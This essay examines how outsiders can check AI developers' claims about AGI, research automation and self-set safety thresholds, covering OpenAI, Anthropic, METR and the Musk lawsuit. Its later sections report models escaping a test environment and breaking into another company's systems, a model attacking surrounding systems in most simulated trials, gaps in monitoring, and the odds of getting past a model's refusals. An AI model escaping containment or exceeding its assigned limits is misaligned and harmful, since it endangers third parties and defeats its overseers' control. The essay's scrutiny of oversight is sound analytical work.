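The companies had ordinary commercial reasons for the change and might have made it even if they had agreed on a perfect test, so it doesn't necessarily mean they had found AGI impossible to define. Siegler, in *Microsoft Claws Away 'The Clause' as OpenAI Claws Back Some Independence*, reads it as a trade in which OpenAI gave up the clause and got permission to sell its models through Amazon's cloud, where its rival Anthropic was gaining customers. Microsoft had objected to the Amazon deal but hadn't gone to court. OpenAI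 was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a capped payment with an end date is easier to explain to investors than one that depends on AGI.

The change doesn't show how soon either company expected AGI. Suppose a declaration would have saved OpenAI $20 billion. The clause would then have been worth about $2 billion to OpenAI if it saw a 10% chance of a verified declaration in time, and about $10 billion if it saw a 50% chance. Outsiders could estimate that probability if they knew what OpenAI received for the clause, but they can't tell, because the companies changed the exclusivity, the payments and the cap at the same time.

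The 2019 licence covered only technology that came before AGI. In 2025 the companies set a 2032 end date for Microsoft's rights to models and products, and in 2026 they set an end date for its revenue share too. Both companies had good lawyers and billions of dollars at stake, and each revision made less of the contract depend on AGI. Together, the revisions suggest more strongly than the last one alone that AGI was a burdensome condition to keep in a contract, even though none of the tests was ever used.

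Removing the clause also changed the consequences of claiming AGI. In September 2026, when OpenAI's president linked GPT-6 Astra to the creation of AGI, none of Microsoft's published rights depended on whether he was correct, so OpenAI no longer had that financial reason to exaggerate. But OpenAI also no longer had to submit a formal declaration of AGI to outside experts, as the 2025 terms had required.

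### Musk v. OpenAI

In early 2024, Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, filed a lawsuit in a California state court asking the judge to find that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore fell outside Microsoft's licence. He withdrew the case before any ruling. He filed again in federal court a few months after the first attempt, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026).

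The federal trial was about whether OpenAI had betrayed the charitable purpose for which Musk donated $38 million. The Information described AGI as always present in the courtroom but never quite discussed. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI.

On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the verdict was advisory, but that the judge accepted it the same day and dismissed his claims. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jurors didn't need to decide whether Microsoft had aided the alleged breach. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, DW reports, though the judge said that a substantial amount of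 evidence supported the finding on timing. An appeal on timing probably wouldn't lead a court to decide whether any OpenAI system was AGI.

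## What can outsiders check when a developer says it has reached its own milestone?

Since OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the expert panel, OpenAI has judged its progress against its own goals. The "automated research intern" is a useful example because OpenAI set the deadline almost a year in advance and then announced that it had met it.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set deadlines of September 2026 for an AI assistant at the level of a research intern and March 2028 for a more advanced AI researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the first goal as an "autonomous AI research intern" that could handle tasks that take a person a few days. AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an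 AI Research Intern*, a third-hand account, adds that the intern would make small scientific discoveries.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached the goal. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defined a research intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction". Some of these tasks should take a skilled researcher a few days. The task length matches Heaven's description, but "under human direction" has replaced "autonomous", and the definition doesn't require any discoveries.

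It's hard to say whether OpenAI made the goal easier. Human interns also work under direction, and the earlier descriptions are other people's accounts of what OpenAI meant. None of those accounts includes a success rate, a list of tasks or a limit on human help, so outsiders have no earlier test to compare with the September claim. The word "can" in the definition is also ambiguous, because it could describe a system that finishes one three-day task in twenty or one that finishes nineteen.

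Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for setting the goal, writing the definition, taking the measurements and publishing the grade. Plenty of companies do this with their products, but a customer can check a carmaker's claim that its new car travels 500 miles on one charge by buying the car and driving it. OpenAI's customers can use its models but can't try them on OpenAI's internal research.

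In July, Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, suggested a more demanding meaning of "intern". He told Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. OpenAI could test that by giving the model and its summer interns the same assignments and having researchers grade the results without knowing which was which. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published such a comparison.

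### The data behind the claim

Most of OpenAI's September evidence measured how much its researchers used AI agents. The median researcher used more than $600 worth a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the agents together worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Researchers also ran more experiments and asked human colleagues for less technical help. As eWeek points out, the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

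OpenAI also measured whether the agents succeeded, which is much closer to what its definition requires. It used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes of tasks researchers had delegated, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's written account doesn't give a success rate for tasks of a few days, the length its definition mentions.

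On 18 November OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, with estimates of how often agents succeed without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The curve METR uses for time horizons gives a rough idea of what these figures imply for longer tasks. If the typical tasks in the two groups take three and six hours, fitting that curve to the October results gives a success rate of about 18% on tasks that take 24 hours, or three working days. The fit uses only two points, so the true rate could be quite different. A rate of 18%, or even 5%, wouldn't contradict OpenAI's claim, because the definition allows human help and sets no minimum success rate.

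The same curve shows an 80% success rate for tasks of about 17 minutes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam adjusts OpenAI's data for ambiguous requests and faulty tools and gets 16 minutes. From similar data that Google published, he gets about nine minutes. He argues that AI is far less capable at real research than benchmarks suggest. An employer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised probably cares more about the 80% success rate than the 50% one. Naam could make this argument against OpenAI only because OpenAI had published success rates by task length.

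### Problems with the success rates

The November success rates varied greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also gives rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train.

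An overall average can therefore change when researchers change what they delegate. Suppose they use agents only for monitoring and for writing that kind of code. The same agents would average a 36% success rate if monitoring made up a fifth of the tasks, and 68% if it made up four-fifths. OpenAI warned that such changes might explain part of the improvement since March, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial...* (2026). The average could also understate improvement, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work. OpenAI could separate changes in the agents from changes in the tasks by giving each new model the same set of old tasks.

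Another problem is that OpenAI's September graph left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. If agents succeeded at 40 tasks, failed at 40, and the outcomes of another 20 were unclear, the reported success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Readers can't tell how much this matters without knowing how many tasks OpenAI left out.

According to Infobae, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers also said they would rather work with the company's latest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. This is the closest the November report comes to comparing the model with a person, but it records only what the researchers say they would choose. Nobody measured the engineer's work, and the researchers work for the company that makes the model.

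### What would count as an automated researcher?

OpenAI's next goal is to build an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. In September it described this as a system that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). It didn't specify a success rate, a type of project or a human comparison group.

A generous reader could say that OpenAI's agents already do this, since they help with research under supervision. A stricter reader could hold them to the goal of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who told Heaven he envisioned "a whole research lab in a data center". The October agents fell far short of that goal. Researchers who worked on training GPT-6 Astra credited people with all its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited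 Codex with key insights.

OpenAI still has time to say which definition it means. If it waits until it has results, it can choose the one that fits them.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index on 17 September. According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, the index rates research and engineering work at Anthropic on a scale from AL0 to AL5. Epoch AI, an outside organization, designed the scale, but Anthropic applied it.

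| Level | What the AI does | Share of work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | Anything from nothing to less than AL3 | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | About two-thirds |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | All of it, with no human in the loop | None |

The figure for AL4 had been below 1% in February. "Leads" is a confusing name for this level. A person who leads a research project normally decides what to investigate, but at AL4 a human can still choose the problem, write the prompt and supervise the work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that AL5 is the first level at which an AI would identify a problem by itself, then develop, test and deploy the solution. The headline of Ghaffary's Bloomberg story, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of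 its research and development*, is a little further from the definition because it replaces "leads" with "drives".

The 26% also depends on how Anthropic divides its work into tasks and how much each task counts, the same problem as with "most" work in OpenAI's Charter.

Anthropic took its evidence from internal records, including Slack messages, and noted that it used its own models as raters. A model might overestimate AI's share of the work, or rely on an engineer's exaggerated account of how much Claude had done. Small rating errors matter because so much of the work is at AL3. Suppose the true shares are 70% at AL3 and 20% at AL4, and the rater places one in ten AL3 tasks a level too high. Anthropic would then report 27% at AL4, about a third more than the true share.

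Lenient rating probably can't explain the whole rise since February, though. If Anthropic rated both months the same way and already had a lot of work at AL3 in February, the same leniency should have raised the earlier figure too. Anthropic could resolve most of this doubt by asking outsiders to rate a random sample of the tasks and publishing how often their ratings matched the models' ratings.

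### A test with other people's research questions

Peter Kirgis and colleagues, based mainly at Princeton, tried a different approach in July 2026, described in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the questions and write a paper. The agents couldn't look up the answers because nobody had published them. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

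Kirgis and colleagues spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out why. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but tried them on poor or synthetic data and soon abandoned them. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course. When an AI reviewer criticised their drafts, they mostly added caveats. They also left more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

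Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach, which they had spent months on. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both possible biases. Newer models might do better.

The result doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim about the intern, which covers only well-defined tasks. It matters more for the 2028 goal, since an automated researcher would presumably have to choose promising directions and abandon bad ones. A similar test would also work for the intern. A university group could pick a self-contained part of an unpublished project, such as an experiment that took a student three days, and give it to an agent and to a second student. Reviewers who hadn't done the original work could then grade both results without knowing which was the agent's.

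### METR's view from inside Anthropic

Anthropic let METR inspect internal data and interview staff between 12 August and 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though it said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

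The access made a difference because Anthropic had several unreleased models that outsiders couldn't otherwise have included in a trend. In the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at 1.7 times. With the newer models added, METR got 1.9 times on the same kind of index. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

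According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the best internal model said in informal Slack polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because one person's speedup is not the same as the whole company's. If an engineer writes code 12 times as fast but still waits a week for an experiment to finish, the project may hardly speed up.

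Outsiders have to take much of a developer's claim on trust. According to METR's account, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The terms allowed METR to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether a conclusion depended on it. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster.

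OpenAI and Anthropic allowed different kinds of checking. Anyone can recalculate OpenAI's November figures, as Naam did, but readers have to trust that its classifier judged the tasks correctly. METR could examine Anthropic's data directly, but almost nobody can examine METR's full reasoning. METR doesn't accept payment for its work, which is a reason to trust it, though it depends on AI companies for access to their models and data.

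### Brockman and the "AGI era"

Some claims are too vague for either kind of checking. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, journalists asked its president, Greg Brockman, whether the model could herald AGI. He answered, "I think it might be about this model."

International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) printed this reply under a headline in which OpenAI "Says It Marks The Beginning Of The 'AGI Era'". The reply as quoted doesn't contain the phrase "AGI era". It is hedged with "I think" and "might", and "about" probably means that people may one day date AGI to around the time of this model. The headline turned one executive's guess into a company statement, and Live Science's headline made a similar change. OpenAI was partly responsible, since its president could expect reporters to play up any answer other than no.

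When ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, it could name specific abilities that its games don't test. Brockman's remark would be difficult to refute in the same way, because he didn't give a definition and outsiders can't check in 2026 whether his guess about how people will look back on that year is right.

### Bets, forecasts and Ng's test

Other people have tried to write down in advance what would count. At the end of 2024 Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, where he advised on readiness for AGI. They listed ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Seven are fairly concrete, such as following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and producing 10,000 lines of code without bugs. The other three are to write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays and make Nobel-calibre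 scientific discoveries, all with little or no human help.

Brundage needs at least one of the last three tasks, because an AI that did all seven concrete ones would still be one short. The last three are the hardest to judge, since a book can be of Pulitzer calibre without winning the prize. Some of the concrete tasks are also open to argument. One requires AI to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours. Brundage could cite Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, and Marcus could reply that small grid puzzles aren't "almost any" video game. The bet has more than a year to run.

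The forecasting site Metaculus has a question from 2020 about when developers will announce the first "weakly general" AI. A single system has to meet four conditions:

- reliably pass a text-only Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of Winograd's sentences, such as WinoGrande;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American university admissions exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
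- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified enough to, for example, explain its answer to an exam question or describe what it is doing in the game.

These conditions are much more precise than OpenAI's definition of an intern, but some are now hard to apply. The Loebner Prize no longer exists, so someone has to decide what would have won it. The limit on SAT exams in the training data made sense when training sets were small and specialised. Today's language models learn from huge collections of text that probably contain far more than ten SAT exams, so a model could get every question right and still not qualify. Outsiders can't check how many exams a model was trained on, because leading developers don't publish their training data. Metaculus still listed the question as open in July 2026, although models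 had by then passed a version of the Turing test and come close to 90% on WinoGrande.

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, complains that businesses claim to be close to AGI by setting a low bar. He proposes a test that is harder to prepare for, because the AI isn't told in advance what work it will do. In this Turing-AGI Test, the candidate is either an AI or a skilled professional, and gets a computer with internet access, a browser and video calls. A judge designs several days of work for the candidate. For example, the judge might train it as a call-centre operator, then have it take calls and give it feedback. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

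This would also measure learning on the job, which GDPval leaves out. But Ng doesn't say how many jobs the AI must do, how many judges there should be, or how to choose the human. Two judges could reach opposite verdicts on the same system if one picked call-centre work and the other picked video editing. Ng thought that every system might fail, and that this would be useful because it would reduce hype. Nobody appears to have published a trial of the test.

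Writing the terms early, or having an outsider write them, changes who benefits from ambiguity but doesn't remove it. If Brundage claims that a novel is good enough for a Pulitzer, Marcus has a strong incentive to object. When OpenAI decides whether its own system is good enough to be an intern, nobody with equal access to the evidence has an incentive to dispute the decision.

### Making a self-set goal checkable

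OpenAI could make the 2028 goal much easier to check by publishing a pass mark now. For example, it could promise that its system will complete half of a random sample of month-long research projects, with no human help after the first request, to a standard that outside researchers accept. People would argue about whether that is the right test of a researcher, but they would know what OpenAI had promised and could tell if it later changed the promise.

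When the date comes, outsiders will also need to know how OpenAI chose the projects, how many had unclear results, and how often its automatic grader agreed with human graders. As with any benchmark score, readers can't tell whether OpenAI has picked the best run unless it publishes the number of attempts.

McCandlish's reason for secrecy is a good one for a training method that makes research faster, but much weaker for success rates or the rate at which human and AI graders agree, because a rival could learn little from these about building a better model. OpenAI has already published success rates by task length and type. An outside reviewer could privately inspect evidence that would help a rival, provided the company agrees beforehand which figures the reviewer may publish regardless of the result. METR's review would have been more useful to outsiders under terms like these.

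## Do developers keep to the danger thresholds they set themselves?

A developer gains from announcing that it has reached a goal such as the research intern. It has less incentive to announce that a model has become dangerous, because it has usually promised to respond by adding safeguards, delaying the release or stopping training. The leading developers publish these promises in documents called safety frameworks, which some laws now require.

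### From a feared harm to a pause

In a safety framework, a developer identifies a harm, then the ability a model would need to cause it, and then sets out how it will test for that ability and respond. METR (2025) published a template for such policies that follows much the same order.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. OpenAI is concerned with harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, because it could do serious damage even if it were never released.

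OpenAI runs automated tests on its models. Certain scores, fixed in advance, suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI can also ask experts to investigate further. A group of senior staff reviews the results and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, and a board committee oversees them.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because models that improve very quickly could outpace the people checking them, but they set it at different levels. Zinner (2026) describes Anthropic's threshold in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

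| Developer | Threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | As useful as giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" |
| OpenAI, Critical | A "superhuman research-scientist agent", or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Anthropic | AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve |
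| Google DeepMind, September 2025 version | The use of AI makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past |

OpenAI's example of the Critical level is an improvement that takes four weeks instead of the roughly 20 it would have taken in 2024. A company that made the same improvement in ten weeks would have doubled its pace. That would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's Critical level, and Google DeepMind would have to decide whether it was "substantially" faster.

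OpenAI's High threshold also explains why its November survey asked researchers to choose between its latest internal model and a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. The question closely matches the wording of the threshold, and nearly all the researchers chose the internal model, so OpenAI may be at or near that threshold.

### Why "cannot rule out" is often enough

Being unable to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold is different from showing that it has. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can break into well-defended computer networks by itself, and begins with practice puzzles. If the model fails the puzzles, it almost certainly can't break into a real network, so the tester can rule the ability out. If it solves them all, the tester can't rule the ability out but hasn't shown that the model has it, because the model may still fail against a real network, which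 is larger and has people defending it.

OpenAI accepts this distinction in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with AI laws. It says it has treated models as over a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had reached it. It also treats any test result as a lower bound on ability, because someone may later find a better way to use the model. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a better way of using a model can raise its results.

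Developers have a good reason to act before they have proof. For example, a delay that costs $1 billion is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.5% chance of preventing harm that would cost $200 billion. But most of the harm would fall on other people, so a company that counted only its own losses would wait for much stronger evidence. A published promise to act early is partly a way to commit the company to counting everyone's losses.

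Scores can also rise too fast for a slow investigation to keep up. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of security puzzles in August 2025, and a later OpenAI model scored 76% in November. OpenAI then began planning as though every new model could reach the High level. It first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

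However, such an announcement may reflect tests that have become too easy rather than a dangerous model. A developer with only easy tests will soon be unable to rule out danger, and readers can't tell which explanation is correct.

### Astra reaches the Critical level

A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity in two ways. It can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working attacks without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

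On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI "cannot rule out" this level for its unreleased model Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use in which the model could act as an agent.

Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed a broader slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI started that run on 28 August, then designated Astra as Critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

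By then OpenAI had stronger evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. Because Astra's training data might have included those flaws, OpenAI built a new version of the test using 20 recently disclosed flaws. During this test, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported. In separate trials run by experts, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks on both.

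These results show Astra doing what OpenAI feared, at least a few times. It's less clear that they meet the written definition, because a browser and an operating system aren't obviously "many" critical systems. OpenAI also didn't publish the scores it had fixed in advance. The company seems to have resolved the doubt in favour of caution, which is a good use of its discretion. But a less careful company could use the same discretion to say that its model hadn't yet reached "many".

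OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. The general version refuses advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI initially limited that use to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later.

### What the framework required

| Framework of April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Halt development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Paused Astra work that didn't meet new security rules and let the rest continue |
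| Sufficiently minimise the risks during development | Isolated its test environments, extended its monitoring and delayed its largest training run |
| Sufficiently minimise the risks before release | Trained Astra to refuse more requests, monitored its use and restricted its advanced abilities |
| OpenAI "expects" to update the framework before any model reaches the Critical level | Announced a revision on 18 August but doesn't appear to have published it before the designation |

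The biggest difference is that the framework uses the word "halt" for a Critical model, while Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, "as required" by the framework.

OpenAI has two possible defences. The first is that on 7 August it hadn't concluded that Astra was Critical, so strictly the rule didn't yet apply. That is hard to reconcile with its practice of treating a model as over a threshold when it can't rule that out. OpenAI could also argue that its new security rules were the missing standard, and that it halted everything that failed to meet them. This is more convincing, but OpenAI wrote the standard when it already had a model that needed one. It also restarted its largest training run four days before it made the designation that would have triggered the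 halt. OpenAI probably kept to the purpose of its promise, but it kept to the wording only on a generous reading.

The release decision is also hard to check, because the framework doesn't say how small a risk must be to count as "sufficiently" minimised. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* made a similar complaint in 2025, calling even the standard for High models "super vague". In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden cybersecurity help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, a user would have about a 51% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once in eight tries. OpenAI has other defences, including monitoring that can stop a task and restrictions on suspicious accounts, so the real risk should be much lower, but without a stated limit nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it is low enough.

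The framework also did little to prevent the summer's best-known failure, in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI had rated one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, High, which is below Critical. A threshold based on ability doesn't help much if the company's precautions fail below it, and OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitoring hadn't covered all the training and testing in which models used tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped.

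### Thresholds that changed as models approached

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated risks as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI had promised not to release a model rated above "medium", according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). In April 2025, OpenAI removed the low and medium levels, saying they had played no practical part in its safety work.

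OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a danger. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) points out that the company's recent models had already reached "medium" in that category, so one more step could have blocked a release. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that it could deal with political manipulation through its rules for users. There is some sense in this, because a slow change in public opinion is hard to trace to one model, whereas a cyberattack usually has a date and a victim. Goldman and Kahn found outside experts divided over the revision.

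OpenAI didn't loosen every threshold, although the timing of its changes looks bad. Either of two criteria can place a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. One has kept the same wording since 2023, and Astra still met it.

The 2025 framework also has a clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI has to announce the change, judge that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the rival. The argument for the clause is that holding back a model prevents little harm once a similar one is available elsewhere. The weakness is that the least careful company can end up setting the standard. If OpenAI's safeguards were worth 8 out of 10 and a rival released a similar model at 4, the requirement to remain more protective would still allow OpenAI to drop to 5. OpenAI doesn't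 appear to have used the clause for Astra.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Under version 3.0, it would no longer pause for that reason unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that pausing alone would leave less careful companies in front. This is a serious argument, but the change removes the promise in a close race, when people would most want it.

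Critics have repeatedly objected to the change. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list in which Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, writes that version 3 "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop". Calvin also objects that the separate framework Anthropic wrote for regulators has no binding rules on the company's internal use of models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded by listing costly choices the company had made, such as delaying its Mythos model and declining to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Mowshowitz accepts that these were costly but suspects that circumstances forced some of them. The choices are evidence that Anthropic sometimes acts with restraint, but they don't commit it to doing so in future.

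In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still promises to stop in one case. He thinks AI can be built safely and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". A stop would now depend on what Anthropic's leaders believe, which outsiders can't test.

Version 3.0 did add a public roadmap of dated safety goals, which outsiders can follow. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of each goal the company has completed or changed. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal of building, by January 2027, a system that finds ways around the company's biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all its paid outside testers combined. It reported success in October. Anthropic assessed the result itself, but readers can at least confirm that it didn't rewrite the goal afterwards. However, Anthropic doesn't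 have to stop training if it misses a goal like this.

### Anthropic's doubling threshold

In November 2026, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors in documents that it had crossed its threshold for faster AI research. In an early version of the documents, it had said it might soon reach the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which retells a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic admitted it hadn't always noticed accelerations promptly.

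On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the safety report for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model probably hadn't met the threshold. The next day the company told investors that it had determined the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

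This goes further than "cannot rule out", because Anthropic acted partly on a forecast. The available measurements couldn't have settled the matter. METR estimated the acceleration at Anthropic at about two times, with a range of 1.3 to three. If Anthropic measures from the same starting pace, the low end is well under the threshold and the high end is well over it.

It's harder to say what crossing the threshold changed. Anthropic said it was considering an update to its policy to keep people in control of how it develops models. On 30 November, Amodei announced in an essay that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. He recommended 60 to 90 days in the same essay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*.

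The difference between waiting 14 days and waiting 60 to 90 days is large if new models come quickly. If a company produces a new generation every 120 days and normally puts each model to work on the next one immediately, the shorter wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 12%, while the longer one could lengthen it by 50% to 75%. Staff can use older models in the meantime, so the actual delay would be shorter. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's idea of best practice "woefully inadequate" and objects that the company is still racing towards superintelligence while it tries to set a good example.

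### Evidence that the standards had an effect

The best evidence is OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the model, which it had planned to release in October, because in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its assigned work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed in November that the company had held it back to meet its safety standards.

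The model failed a standard of behaviour rather than crossing a new threshold of ability. The two are connected, because a model that stays within its limits needs fewer external barriers, and a Critical model that ignores them could do great damage. In August, Astra had appeared to stay within its limits. In one simulated test, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. The failure of Astra's successor shows why OpenAI can't assume that a good result for one model will hold for the next. GPT-6.2 Astra was out by late November, so the standard seems to have delayed OpenAI by weeks rather than years.

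OpenAI made other sacrifices. Its new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and *People must remain in control of the future* says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI gives no figure for this. It also had an obvious reason to slow down besides its framework, since a company might well pause after a public break-in to protect its reputation or avoid being sued.

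Anthropic's latest delay is easier to separate from such pressures. It put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used some of the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January, but Anthropic hasn't published the conditions that would satisfy it.

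Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that both companies were slowing some of their work but that neither was halting development. Self-set standards have so far delayed models, restricted access to them and in one case prevented a release. They haven't yet been tested in the harder case where a company is behind its rivals and has no safe version to offer instead.

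### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

OpenAI complains that it makes these decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. On 30 November it proposed common thresholds, which developers could cross only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. At the first, they would mainly have to show that they could still monitor what their models were doing.

It would base the thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. If a model gives the correct next token, or chunk of text, the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on over N tokens, then

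perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives each a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2, which is better because it is lower.

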